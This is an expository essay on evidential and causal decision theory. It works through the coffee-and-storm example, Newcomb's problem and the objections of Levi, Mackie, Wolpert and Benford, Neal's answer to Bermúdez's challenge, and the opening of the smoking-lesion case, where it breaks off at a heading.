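# Underdescribed decision problems and what they show about decision theories

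## The two theories and what a test case must state

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is not certain what her choice will lead to. Most decision theorists broadly agree that she should weight how much she wants each possible outcome by how likely she thinks it is, and take the act with the highest weighted average. They disagree about which probabilities to use. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), which Richard Jeffrey set out in *The Logic of Decision* in 1965, she should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. According to causal decision theory (CDT), which Allan Gibbard, William Harper, David Lewis and others developed from the 1970s on, she should choose the act she expects to have the best effects, and ignore anything the act indicates but does not cause.

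In ordinary life the two theories nearly always give the same advice, so philosophers invent cases to tell them apart. The most famous is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already filled a box with money or left it empty, based on a forecast of what the agent will do. Philosophers usually argue from such a case that one theory recommends something foolish in it and is therefore wrong. But many of the cases leave out facts needed to apply the theories. The statistician Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that the models in this literature are "often under-specified". The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez challenged anyone who thinks that Newcomb's problem counts against EDT to produce a "fully described decision problem" of that kind. Another statistician, Neal (2026), takes up this challenge in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*.

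### The two formulas

An act is something the agent can do at will. A state is a way the world might be, described fully enough that the state and the act together settle everything she cares about. The states must exclude one another and leave no possibility out. Her utility u(a,s) is a number for how much she wants what she gets if she does a and the state is s. Her credence P(s) is her degree of belief in s, between 0 and 1, and P(s|a) is her credence in s on the supposition that she does a, which equals P(s and a) divided by P(a). EDT scores each act by

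V(a) = Σ P(s|a) u(a,s)

where the sum runs over all the states, and recommends the act with the highest score.

A textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, illustrates this with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Her utilities are 1 for passing after studying, −8 for failing after studying, 5 for passing without studying, and −2 for failing without studying. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Then V(study) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and V(not study) = 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

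CDT scores acts by a different sum:

U(a) = Σ P(k) u(a,k)

Each k is what Lewis called a dependency hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that such a hypothesis specifies in full detail how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on her present acts. Three hypotheses matter for the student: she will pass whatever she does, she will pass only if she studies, or she will fail whatever she does. Credences of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 in these would fit the textbook's figures, and they give U(study) = 0.1 and U(not study) = −0.6, as before. The theories agree because studying is evidence of passing only to the extent that it helps cause passing.

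The CDT formula uses P(k) rather than P(k|a). It gives each dependency hypothesis the same weight for every act because the agent cannot now change which hypothesis is true. This is only correct if the k's are beyond her influence. A student who treats "I will pass" and "I will fail" as dependency hypotheses will decide not to study, because not studying is better in both cases. Her mistake is to ignore the effect of studying on whether she passes.

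CDT has several versions. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow argues that they differ mainly in how much they assume to be settled about what would happen if the agent performed each act. When chance is involved, for instance, a hypothesis k may settle only the odds of each outcome, and u(a,k) is then an average over those outcomes. Gallow shows that the versions coincide if each act has a definite result under each hypothesis and the agent has no special foreknowledge of how chance events will turn out.

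### Coffee before a storm

A falling barometer is good evidence of a storm but does not help cause one. A drop in air pressure causes both. Pushing the needle back up does not affect the weather, and EDT does not recommend it, because someone who knows she moved the needle learns nothing about the weather from its position. The two theories can disagree only when the agent's own act, like the falling barometer, is evidence of something it does not cause.

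Suppose, then, that falling pressure gives Ruth headaches, and that she tends to drink coffee when her head aches. A storm tonight would flatten the beans in her garden, with a utility of −20. A cup of coffee is worth 1 to her in any weather. She is sure that coffee has no effect on storms. Her credence that the pressure is falling is 0.5. She thinks a storm 90% likely if it is falling and 10% likely if it is steady, and she expects to drink coffee with probability 0.8 on a falling evening and 0.2 on a steady one. It follows that her credence in falling pressure, given that she drinks coffee, is 0.8. Her credence in a storm is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 if she drinks it, and by the same route 0.26 if she does not. EDT gives

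V(coffee) = 0.74 × (−19) + 0.26 × 1 = −13.8
V(no coffee) = 0.26 × (−20) + 0.74 × 0 = −5.2

For CDT there are two dependency hypotheses, a storm whatever she drinks and no storm whatever she drinks, each with credence 0.5:

U(coffee) = 0.5 × (−19) + 0.5 × 1 = −9
U(no coffee) = 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 0 = −10

EDT recommends going without the coffee, and CDT recommends drinking it. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, going without is auspicious but not efficacious, because it is evidence of a good outcome but does not help cause one. Most people would side with CDT here, so the case appears to refute EDT.

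Statisticians would recognise this pattern as confounding, in which two things are correlated because they share a cause and not because one affects the other. Sjölander draws such cases as diagrams. Ruth's would have arrows from pressure to coffee and to storm, but none from coffee to storm. Sjölander then distinguishes the average utility of people who in fact drink coffee from the average utility people would have if an outside intervention made them all drink it. To calculate the second average, he removes the equation that makes coffee depend on pressure and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In Ruth's case, the two averages differ only because of the arrow from pressure to coffee, which this step removes.

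If Ruth first looks at a barometer in her hall and it shows falling pressure, her credence in a storm is 0.9 whether or not she drinks coffee. Then V(coffee) = −17 and V(no coffee) = −18, so EDT recommends the coffee. If the needle is steady, the scores are −1 and −2, and EDT still recommends it. The reading screens off the coffee from the storm because, once she knows the reading, learning that she drinks coffee no longer changes the probability of a storm. In general, a fact C screens off a sign S from an effect E when P(E | C and S) = P(E | C). If pressure affects her coffee drinking only through a headache she can feel, noticing whether her head aches also screens off the coffee from the storm, and she doesn't need the barometer. Defenders of EDT generalized this into the tickle defense, which holds that an agent who knows her own desires and inclinations already has the evidence that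 her act would otherwise give her.

### What a case has to fix

Without the numbers, the story is that Ruth tends to drink coffee before storms, does not want a storm, and is deciding whether to have a cup. This case is underdescribed, meaning that its story leaves out a fact on which some theory's advice depends. A completion of the case fills in what the story leaves out. In one completion Ruth has not yet looked at the barometer, in another she has, and EDT's advice differs between the two.

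EDT needs the agent's own credence in each state given each act and everything else she knows. Neal therefore distinguishes the probabilities of an outside observer, who has only the record of past cases, from those of the person choosing, who also knows where she lives, what she has read and which way she is leaning. He holds that EDT must use the second kind. Sjölander also wants to separate subjective from objective probabilities, but he defines an EDT agent as one who maximises her estimate of a *population* average. On that definition Ruth would go without coffee even after reading the barometer, because what she learns from it does not change the average for coffee drinkers in general. Neal's is the better interpretation of the theory that philosophers defend, which has always used the agent's total evidence. But two writers in the same year used the name EDT for rules that give Ruth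 opposite advice, so anyone who writes a test case should state whose probabilities it uses.

The causal structure matters most for CDT, which cannot be applied until the case states what depends on what. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) counts this against causal theories, because many of them require states that are independent of the acts and a unique outcome for each pair of act and state, while EDT requires neither. EDT does allow more freedom in how the states are divided, but it often needs more information about probabilities than CDT does. In Ruth's case, coffee is better than no coffee by 1 under both dependency hypotheses, so CDT recommends coffee whatever credence she gives to each, whereas EDT could not recommend anything until the story supplied the probabilities 0.74 and 0.26. CDT loses this advantage when no act is best under every dependency hypothesis.

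The payoffs in a test case must cover everything the agent cares about. If Ruth would enjoy an evening of feeling hopeful about her beans, going without coffee has a benefit that CDT must count. Neal rules out such complications in Newcomb's problem by stipulating that only money counts, that utility rises in proportion to it, and that the agent does not want to influence later predictions or what other people receive.

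The case must also specify what the agent knows about herself, which is the detail authors most often leave out. This includes how she makes decisions as well as whether her head hurts. The figures 0.8 and 0.2 describe Ruth only if she sometimes reaches for the coffee because her head hurts. If she always calculates V and acts on the result, it is hard to see how the pressure could still affect what she drinks. Sjölander makes this point about a parallel case in which a gene inclines people to smoke. If everyone in his model followed EDT or CDT, the gene would have no effect on who smoked, so the correlation depends on some people following neither theory.

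### The form of a counterexample

Written out, an argument from a case to the falsity of a theory goes like this:

1. The case is possible.
2. In it, the theory recommends act A.
3. A is irrational in it.
4. So the theory is false.

Argument by counterexample is valid here because a theory of rational choice is a claim about every case, so a single exception refutes it. *Causal Decision Theory is false*, for example, constructs a case in which CDT recommends a bet that the agent is certain to lose over one that she is certain to win, calls this advice plainly wrong, and concludes that CDT "stands refuted".

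Much of the disagreement is over whether A is irrational, and the evidence on that question is mostly intuition. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes the standard thought experiments as ways to probe intuitions about rational action. Sjölander wants a firmer standard and proposes ranking theories by the average utility a population would get if a policy-maker could make everyone follow a given theory. This measure is clear, but it doesn't show whether a theory gives one person good advice in a particular case, which is what a counterexample tests. A theory might be excellent to teach in schools and still recommend a foolish act to someone on one occasion. Neal still relies on intuition, but tries to describe cases concretely enough for readers to apply common sense.

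The other two premises can fail before anyone's intuitions come into it, because of a defect in the case.

One defect in a test case is to state a long-run frequency that does not fix the agent's credences. Suppose the records for Ruth's town show a storm after 74% of the evenings on which a resident drank coffee and after 26% of the others. A critic puts these figures into the EDT formula and concludes that EDT recommends going without coffee. But Ruth may have seen the barometer, or she may drink coffee every evening out of habit, whether or not she has a headache. In either case the record is just as accurate, but her credence in a storm is the same whether or not she drinks, so EDT recommends the coffee. The critic's premise about what EDT recommends is therefore false. Neal guards against this by explicitly requiring, in Newcomb's problem, that nothing the agent knows while deliberating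 move her credence that the prediction is right, given either act, away from the predictor's known accuracy.

A correlation whose cause is not stated can mislead readers in a less obvious way. Suppose a story reports only that people who drink coffee in the evening sleep badly. If the coffee keeps them awake, EDT recommends going without it, and so does CDT if sleep matters enough, so the recommendation is not irrational. If worry causes both the coffee drinking and the bad sleep, and the agent knows whether she is worried, EDT does not recommend going without coffee. A critic of EDT needs a completion in which there is a common cause, the agent cannot detect it, and her choice would still be evidence of it. A reader who is not told which completion is meant can easily take EDT's recommendation from one and the irrationality from another, and so accept a refutation that no single completion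 supports. Formal models help here. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) claims that its notation makes explicit the assumptions under which CDT does better than EDT, so that one can check which problems satisfy them.

A case is incoherent if its stated conditions cannot all hold together for an agent who is free to choose. Suppose a forecast on Ruth's fridge states whether she will drink coffee tonight, such forecasts are never wrong, she has read it, and she is free to do as she likes. If she does the opposite of what it says, the forecast is wrong, so the premise that the case is possible fails. Sealing the forecast in an envelope or making it merely reliable creates a new case, and the advice of both theories has to be worked out again. Contradictions in published cases are usually harder to spot. In *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, Ahmed and Price (2011)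 call an example that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius used against EDT "subtly incoherent", in a way that undermines its effectiveness as an objection.

A case refutes a theory, then, if at least one completion of the case makes all three premises true together. A theory handles a case if the completed story is possible and the act the theory recommends is reasonable, as EDT handles Ruth's case once she has looked at the barometer. A case doesn't test a theory if its conditions contradict each other, or if it leaves out so much that no recommendation follows. Such a case is not an objection to the theory, but it doesn't support the theory either, since the theory may still recommend a bad act in a similar case that is coherent.

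Critics of EDT are looking for cases like the one in which Ruth has no barometer and no headache she can notice. The story is coherent, her credences are stated, and EDT recommends going without coffee. A defender can still dispute whether going without is irrational, or whether anyone who really decided by EDT could have those credences about her own coffee.

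## Newcomb's problem and the meaning of the predictor's accuracy

In 1960, William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, thought of the best-known case that separates EDT from CDT, but he never published it. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and discussed it again in 1974 in Gardner's *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*.

A predictor has a long record of correctly forecasting people's choices, including those of many people in the situation the player now faces, and she has enormous confidence in it. In front of her are two boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that she would take only that box, and nothing if it forecast that she would take both. The predictor fills the boxes before she chooses, and she knows all of this. In most later versions she can see the $1,000, and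 only the second box is opaque. One-boxing means taking only the second box, and two-boxing means taking both.

| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let R be the player's credence that the forecast is right, given either act, and let utility rise in step with money. EDT gives

V(one box) = R × 1,000,000
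V(two boxes) = (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000 = 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

With R = 0.9, one-boxing scores 900,000 and two-boxing scores 101,000, so EDT recommends one box. It does so whenever R is above 0.5005. That cutoff depends only on the ratio of the two prizes. If the large prize were $10,000, the cutoff would be 0.55.

For CDT there are two dependency hypotheses: the million is there whatever she takes, or it is absent whatever she takes. If her credence in the first is p, then

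U(one box) = p × 1,000,000
U(two boxes) = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead for every p, so the predictor's accuracy makes no difference to CDT's advice.

Nozick, who favoured two boxes, thought people would disagree only if the predictor was almost certain to be right. He presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor had a 0.6 probability of being right. EDT still recommends one box at that accuracy, since its expected value is 600,000, compared with 401,000 for both. Neal thinks Nozick misjudged what people would do. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* with a solution, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Wolpert and Benford (2010) report in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* that Newcomb himself would have taken one. Benford, who had worked with him, remembered his reason as "why fight a God-like being?"

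Many of the letter writers tried to avoid the argument for two boxes by replacing the states "the million is there" and "the million is not there" with "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". Neither act is then better in both states, because one-boxing does better if the predictor is right and two-boxing does better if the predictor is wrong. EDT gives the same scores under either division. CDT cannot use the new one, because whether the forecast turns out right depends on what the player does now. If the million is in the box, she makes the forecast right by taking one box and wrong by taking both. Treating its correctness as settled is a mistake, like a student treating "I will pass" as settled before deciding whether to study.

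### What "usually right" leaves open

The cutoff of 0.5005 applies to the probability that the forecast is right given each act, whereas Nozick's story gives the predictor's record of success over many people. In *Newcomb's many problems* (1975), the philosopher Isaac Levi objected that this record does not settle that probability. A predictor can be right nearly all the time and still have a poor record with one kind of player, if such players are rare. According to Neal, Levi concluded that the problem as usually told has no determinate solution.

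Suppose that 990 of 1,000 players take both boxes, and the predictor forecasts two-boxing for everyone. The forecasts are right 99% of the time, but the predictor never puts the million in the box, so the ten one-boxers get nothing. For a player who knows this, V(one box) = 0 and V(two boxes) = 1,000, so EDT recommends taking both. EDT also recommends two boxes if 990 players take one box and the predictor always forecasts one-boxing. The forecasts are again 99% right, but every player finds the million, so V(one box) = 1,000,000 and V(two boxes) = 1,001,000.

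The story is easy to misread this way. Neal quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who recalled that he at first saw no puzzle in a predictor who was right 90% of the time. He assumed that almost everyone would take both boxes, so the predictor could safely predict that everyone would.

To see exactly what EDT needs, write r₁ for the probability that the forecast is right given that the player takes one box, and r₂ for the probability that it is right given that she takes both. EDT recommends one box when

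r₁ + r₂ > 1.001

A predictor who makes the same forecast for everyone has r₁ + r₂ = 1, whatever the overall success rate, because the forecast is always right for one act and always wrong for the other. EDT recommends one-boxing only if the predictor can tell the two kinds of player apart at least slightly. An overall rate of 99% guarantees this if players divide evenly, since neither r₁ nor r₂ can then be below 0.98. If only 1% of players take one box, r₁ could be anything from 0 to 1 at the same overall rate.

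Levi is correct that describing the predictor as "usually right" leaves the case underdescribed. The gap is easy to close, and it affects only EDT, since CDT recommends two boxes under every completion given above. Neal replies that the natural reading concerns the predictor's skill, so the accuracy should hold separately for one-boxers and two-boxers, however many there are of each. *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, an alternative version of Wolpert and Benford's analysis, also uses separate probabilities for the two acts, and EDT then recommends one box only if both are large enough. Nozick's own statement of the argument for one box considers each act separately, saying that the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen your choice if you take both boxes, and also if you take one. He clearly meant the predictor to be accurate for each act, although the story's general praise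 of the predictor doesn't entail this.

### Whether any situation fits the story

In 1977 the philosopher J. L. Mackie made the more sweeping claim that no conceivable situation satisfies everything a reader would naturally take the story to require. If he was right, the case is incoherent and cannot count against either theory. Part of his worry was about freedom. Neal reports that Mackie thought it pointless to ask what a player should do if her earlier character already determines what she will do, though he softened this view for an imperfect predictor.

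Some of the *Scientific American* readers had reached similar conclusions. Thirteen called the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four more argued that supposing such a predictor exists leads to a contradiction. A physicist among them pointed out that the predictor would have to know about every light signal due to reach the player's eyes before she chose. Others held that a choice is not genuine if someone else can forecast it almost with certainty. Nozick found this last argument hard to sustain, because the predictor appears to forecast the choice itself, and because predictability does not logically imply that earlier causes determine a decision.

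These complaints have some force against a predictor who is almost never wrong, but much less against one who is right 60% of the time. Even that accuracy is enough for EDT and CDT to recommend different choices. People predict their friends' choices more accurately than that every day, and nobody concludes that the friends aren't free. Infallible predictors raise separate difficulties, which are better discussed with the versions in which the player can see into both boxes.

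Wolpert and Benford locate the conflict in the probabilities. Let y be the player's choice and g the predictor's guess. Two equations hold for their joint probability:

P(y, g) = P(g|y) P(y)
P(y, g) = P(y|g) P(g)

As with any two variables, the joint probability of the player's choice y and the predictor's guess g can be factored as P(g|y)P(y) or as P(y|g)P(g). Wolpert and Benford get two different games from these factorizations by specifying who controls which factor. In the game they call "Fearful", the predictor sets P(g|y), which is how reliably the guess matches the choice, and the player sets P(y). She does best by making it certain that she takes one box. In the game they call "Realist", the predictor sets P(g), and the player sets P(y|g) to the same value for every g, because she has to choose without knowing the guess. She does best by taking both boxes.

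Nobody can play both games at once. Suppose the player takes both boxes with probability 3/4 whatever the predictor has guessed. Then no guess is certain to match her choice, so the predictor does not control P(g|y). Wolpert and Benford conclude that the paradox comes from failing to specify which game is being played. They add that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant, since the two games conflict for almost any error rate.

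Neal objects that the Realist game removes the predictor's skill. If the player's choice is independent of the guess, then r₁ is the probability that the predictor guesses one-boxing and r₂ is the probability that the predictor guesses two-boxing, so r₁ and r₂ add up to 1. The predictor does no better than someone who makes the same forecast for everybody, and EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. Two-boxers also don't have to read the story this way. They can agree that taking both boxes would be strong evidence of an empty box. Under CDT, that evidence is irrelevant to the choice because the act has no effect on the box, and this reasoning doesn't require the choice and the guess to be independent.

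The Fearful game doesn't fit the story either. Wolpert and Benford acknowledge that the choice causally influences the guess in this game, but in Newcomb's story the predictor goes first. If the choice did influence the guess, CDT would recommend one box as well. A game with only two variables also can't represent the structure that most readers have in mind, where the player's psychology at the time of the examination affects both the guess and her later choice. If her psychology is included as a third variable, the guess and the choice can be correlated although neither affects the other, as with Ruth's coffee and the storm. Wolpert and Benford have shown that two ways of completing the story conflict, but both leave out something that the story needs. The predictor's accuracy does affect EDT's advice, which changes at 0.5005.

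### From the predictor's record to the player's own credence

Even if the record shows that the predictor is right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, a player still has to decide whether those figures apply to her. In a letter to *Scientific American*, the economist William Bamberger complained that one-boxers compare the average payoffs of people who take one box and people who take two, when they should compare what a given individual would get from each choice. Nozick agreed that the problem was how to compute a probability for the individual.

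Neal separates the two matters in his list of requirements for a genuine Newcomb problem. Let C be the event that the prediction is correct, and A₁ and A₂ the events that the player takes one box or two. His condition (i) is about an outside observer who has the predictor's record:

P_observer(C|A₁) = P_observer(C|A₂) = R

His condition (k) is about the player:

P_player(C|A₁ and B) = P_player(C|A₂ and B) = R

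B is everything the player knows that might bear on the prediction, including how her deliberation is going so far. Condition (i) is enough to answer Levi, but EDT uses the player's own credences, so it needs condition (k).

*The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger 2019) uses a story to show how the first can hold without the second. On a game show, an oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, has interviewed two contestants. The first contestant, a single working parent of three, takes one box and wins the million. The other contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, whose classmates in the audience have just scoffed at the parent for leaving $1,000 behind. The host asks the student whether Cassandra knew that she studied philosophy, and the student replies that it was the only question Cassandra asked. She takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty.

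Viger and his co-authors favour one-boxing, and their story makes the student look foolish. Neal points out that she chose well by either theory. She has just heard what philosophy students think of one-boxing, and she knows that Cassandra's forecast is based only on her being a philosophy student. So she can infer that the opaque box is almost certainly empty before she decides. Taking one box would not make her any more confident of finding the million. What she knows screens off her choice from the contents of the box, so EDT recommends taking the $1,000.

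Viger and colleagues do assume that Cassandra's success is no accident. In their view, a player's psychological make-up is a common cause of her choice and of what is in the box, and a rational decision must cohere with that make-up, much as a golfer's follow-through belongs to the same swing that struck the ball. But even a lawlike link between make-up and choice doesn't guarantee condition (k), because it doesn't settle how much the player knows about the features Cassandra relied on, and this student knows all of them.

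Neal tries to repair the story by supposing that the student has only just started her course, has never heard what other philosophy students think about the problem, and used to be a military intelligence officer. If she sees herself as a typical philosophy student, her own choice is evidence of what such students do, and so of what Cassandra forecast. If she thinks that her old career sets her apart, she may reason that Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students and still be very bad at predicting former intelligence officers. This reasoning is harder to sustain when the predictor is more accurate. With 90% accuracy, a player might suppose that she belongs to an unusual tenth of the population, but with 99.99% accuracy she would have to suppose that she belongs to an unusual 0.01%.

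Randomized choice separates the two conditions completely. In an example of Neal's, every player leaves the decision to a chance device. Half the players set their device to pick one box with probability 0.8, and the other half set theirs to 0.2. The predictor knows which group each player is in but not how any device will come out, so it forecasts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second. Condition (i) holds with R = 0.8, since the forecast is right for 80% of the people who end up with one box and 80% of those who end up with two. On those figures, EDT seems to favour one box, with an expected payoff of 800,000 against 201,000.

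Now consider a player who has settled on 0.8. She knows that the predictor put her in the first group and filled the opaque box. Given that she takes one box, the forecast is certainly right, and given that she takes both, it is certainly wrong. Her scores are 1,000,000 and 1,001,000, so EDT tells her to take both. A player who has settled on 0.2 knows that the opaque box is empty, and EDT tells her to take both as well. The record is far above the cutoff, and yet EDT two-boxes for every player who has got this far. (The example does need players who then do what their device says. If they all went on to apply EDT, the two groups would disappear.)

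Nozick avoided such cases by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who is going to randomize. Neal finds this arbitrary, and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone who uses logarithms while thinking. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested a rule under which the predictor forecasts the player's probability p of taking one box and puts the million in the opaque box with probability p. EDT then recommends p = 1 and CDT recommends p = 0, so the two theories still disagree. But the predictor is no longer guaranteed to be accurate in the ordinary sense, because it will be wrong half the time about a player who chooses p = 1/2.

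In what Neal calls the impersonal Newcomb problem, condition (k) holds and condition (i) fails. The predictor makes the same forecast for everyone, based on what most people in the population would take. Players know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, but have no idea which. A player who sees herself as typical starts with equal credence in the two possibilities. Given that she takes one box, her credence that one-boxers are the majority is

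(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

and the same goes for two boxes. EDT therefore recommends one box, again by 800,000 to 201,000, although this predictor is right about everyone who makes one of the two choices and wrong about everyone who makes the other. The only thing that separates her from the players in the first example, where 990 of 1,000 took both, is that they knew which choice was the common one. Two-boxers also leave $1,000 richer than one-boxers here, whichever way the forecast went, so an argument from average winnings would favour two boxes.

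### Bermúdez's challenge and Neal's answer

By 2018 many philosophers doubted that Newcomb's problem could ever arise. Ahmed, one of EDT's main defenders, had called it science fiction that no real person would ever face. Bermúdez examined the real-life situations that others had proposed as Newcomb problems and argued that none of them qualified. He challenged EDT's critics to describe a case fully and to explain convincingly how a rational person could come to have the conditional probabilities it requires.

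Neal's answer, in an August 2026 preprint, is a predictor with no special powers who sorts people into categories. A category might be people born in North America who have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimetres. Groups of people differ in nearly all their other habits, and Neal sees no reason why taking one box or two should be an exception.

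In one of his examples, 80% of the population belong to a category in which 5% would take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% would. If the predictor forecasts the more common choice in each category, he correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. The predictor can make these rates equal by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a randomly chosen 13.9% of people in the larger one. He then correctly predicts 77% of each kind of player, which satisfies condition (i).

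Neal's predictor has to deceive some people to find out how those in each category choose, since what they say about an imaginary case may not be what they would do with real money. He tells a first batch of people that he already has some accuracy R, fakes the evidence for it, and watches what they take. If their choices show that he could achieve R, he can tell later players the same thing truthfully. Otherwise he tries again with a lower figure. Neal concedes that this might not work for any figure above 0.5005, but thinks that unlikely.

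There is a little evidence for his view. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 subjects that a computer program had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions. The first box held 20 points. They said that 92% of people who took only the second box had found 250 points in it, against 17% of people who took both. On those figures EDT favours taking only the second box, which has an expected value of 230 points against 62.5 for taking both, and 65% of the subjects did so. The program did not exist, but Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers. They picked the rule after seeing the same 40 people's choices, so it would probably do worse on new subjects, but it could do much worse and still have an accuracy above 0.5005.

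The harder half of Bermúdez's challenge concerns the player's credences. If she knows her category and how the predictor treats it, she is in the same position as the philosophy student, and condition (k) fails. If she doesn't know her category, as most people wouldn't if categories were based on brain volume or gene variants, her credence that she belongs to each category equals that category's share of the population. Her calculation is then the same as the outside observer's, and (k) holds exactly.

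Neal also considers a player who knows her category but has little idea how people in it choose. For her, taking one box is evidence that people like her take one box, and therefore that the predictor forecast it. If the two categories are equal in size, the overall accuracy is 0.7, and she starts with the same expectations about both categories, her credence that the forecast is right is exactly 0.7 whichever act she chooses. If the categories hold 80% and 20% of the population, and she initially treats every rate of one-boxing as equally likely, her credence is about 0.72 if she is in the larger category and 0.63 if she is in the smaller.

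Stronger expectations about how each category chooses can change these figures a lot. In Neal's most extreme example, a player in the smaller category has credence 0.769 that the forecast is right if she takes one box, but only 0.287 if she takes both. As he says, this violates condition (k). But the two figures add up to 1.056, which is above 1.001, so EDT still recommends taking one box, with an expected value of 769,000 against 714,000 for taking both. Condition (k) is therefore stricter than it needs to be just to make the two theories disagree.

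Real people know much more about themselves than which category they belong to. A player might think that her strange religious upbringing has made her reason differently from other people, or she might come up with an argument for taking two boxes that seems too clever for the predictor to have anticipated. Neal suggests keeping the categories secret, or making them so narrow that what seems odd to a player is common in her category. He admits that he cannot guarantee success with actual people, but says his argument only requires a case that readers can imagine without anything fantastic in it. That is enough, because a counterexample has to be possible but need not actually occur. Neal has therefore met Bermúdez's challenge on this point, at least for a suitably ignorant player.

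Whether the case then refutes EDT depends on whether one-boxing in it is irrational, and Neal thinks it is. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in their churches, their food and the books they grew up with. Any of these differences might influence which boxes people take, and the predictor might be working from church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. The player has only a vague idea of all this. But Neal argues that if she knew exactly how her choice and the forecast were connected, she would see that taking both boxes was better, whatever the connection was. He concludes that she should take both even though she doesn't know the connection.

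In reply to a similar argument by the philosopher John Pollock, Ahmed had already argued that the player's choice is evidence about the box before she learns the connection, but not afterwards. Under EDT these are two different decisions, so they can have different right answers. Assuming otherwise means assuming that evidence of this kind doesn't matter, which is the point in dispute. Neal replies that an EDT player would have to pay to learn about the connection even though she will take both boxes whatever she learns, which he finds plainly irrational. But a committed one-boxer can accept this result, so the completed case makes EDT's recommendation definite without proving that it is foolish.

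Neal reaches a different verdict for predictors who are almost never wrong. A predictor cannot achieve an accuracy of 0.9999 by sorting players into categories, because a choice may depend on whether a certain memory happens to surface or a pencil breaks. He thinks the only method that could work is to scan the player's brain and run a detailed simulation of her deliberation before filling the boxes. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that anything with the right functional organisation has a mind, whatever it is made of. The simulation is then conscious, and its thoughts are just like hers. So a player who knows how the prediction works cannot tell whether she is the real player or the simulated one.

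If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real player's box. Suppose she gives each possibility credence 1/2 and wants the real player to do well in either case. Then

U(one box) − U(two boxes) = 1/2 × (−1,000) + 1/2 × 1,000,000 = 499,500

and CDT recommends one box. EDT agrees, by a margin of 999,000 × R. The earlier calculation, in which CDT took both boxes at any accuracy, assumed that the player's choice could not affect what was in the box. Once she might be the simulation, that assumption is no longer safe, so how the predictor works is something that CDT needs to know too.

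The result depends on several assumptions that a reader could reject. Someone who thinks a simulation would not be conscious can be sure that she is the real player, and Neal then treats the case like prediction from categories and recommends taking both boxes. A simulated player who cared nothing for her original would have no reason to take one box on the original's behalf, although Neal doubts that such indifference makes sense. In Nozick's story, the predictor fills the boxes before the player decides, but a player who might be a simulation can't be certain of that. Neal allows that a strict reader might rule out the simulation for that reason. In that case, he says, no Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor is possible, and Mackie would have been right about the version Nozick published.

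## The smoking lesion and correlations with a common cause

Newcomb's problem divides people, so critics of EDT have looked for a more ordinary case in which nearly everyone would reject its advice. The best-known case is the smoking lesion. Susan is deciding whether to smoke. She knows that smokers get lung cancer much more often than nonsmokers, but she is convinced that smoking is harmless. The correlation comes from a lesion, or in some versions a gene, that makes people likely to smoke and, by a separate route, likely to get cancer. Susan would enjoy smoking, but she cares far more about not having cancer.

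The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested in the 1950s that a genetic cause of this kind might explain the cancer rates of real smokers. By the early 1980s philosophers were using the idea against EDT. *Rational Decision Theory* (1983), a dissertation from the University of Illinois at Chicago, lists "Fisher's smoking gene problem" and Newcomb's problem as well-known counterexamples.

Suppose that 20% of people have the lesion. Of those, 90% smoke and 80% get cancer. Of everyone else, 20% smoke and 5% get cancer. Smoking is worth +10 to Susan, and cancer is worth −100. The probability that a smoker has the lesion is

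(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.34 ≈ 0.53

and the probability that a non-smoker has it is 0.02 / 0.66 ≈ 0.03. It follows that 44.7% of smokers get cancer, compared with 7.3% of non-smokers. If Susan takes these figures as her own credences, then

V(smoke) = 10 − 0.447 × 100 = −34.7
V(abstain) = −0.073 × 100 = −7.3

and EDT recommends abstaining. For CDT, her probability of cancer is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2 whatever she does, so U(smoke) = −10 and U(abstain) = −20, and CDT recommends smoking.

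In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reports that almost everyone thinks abstaining is the wrong advice here. Susan would be giving up a pleasure to avoid a disease that abstaining does nothing to prevent.

But the scores of −34.7 and −7.3 use an outside observer's probabilities, and Susan knows much about herself that the observer doesn't.

### The tickle defense

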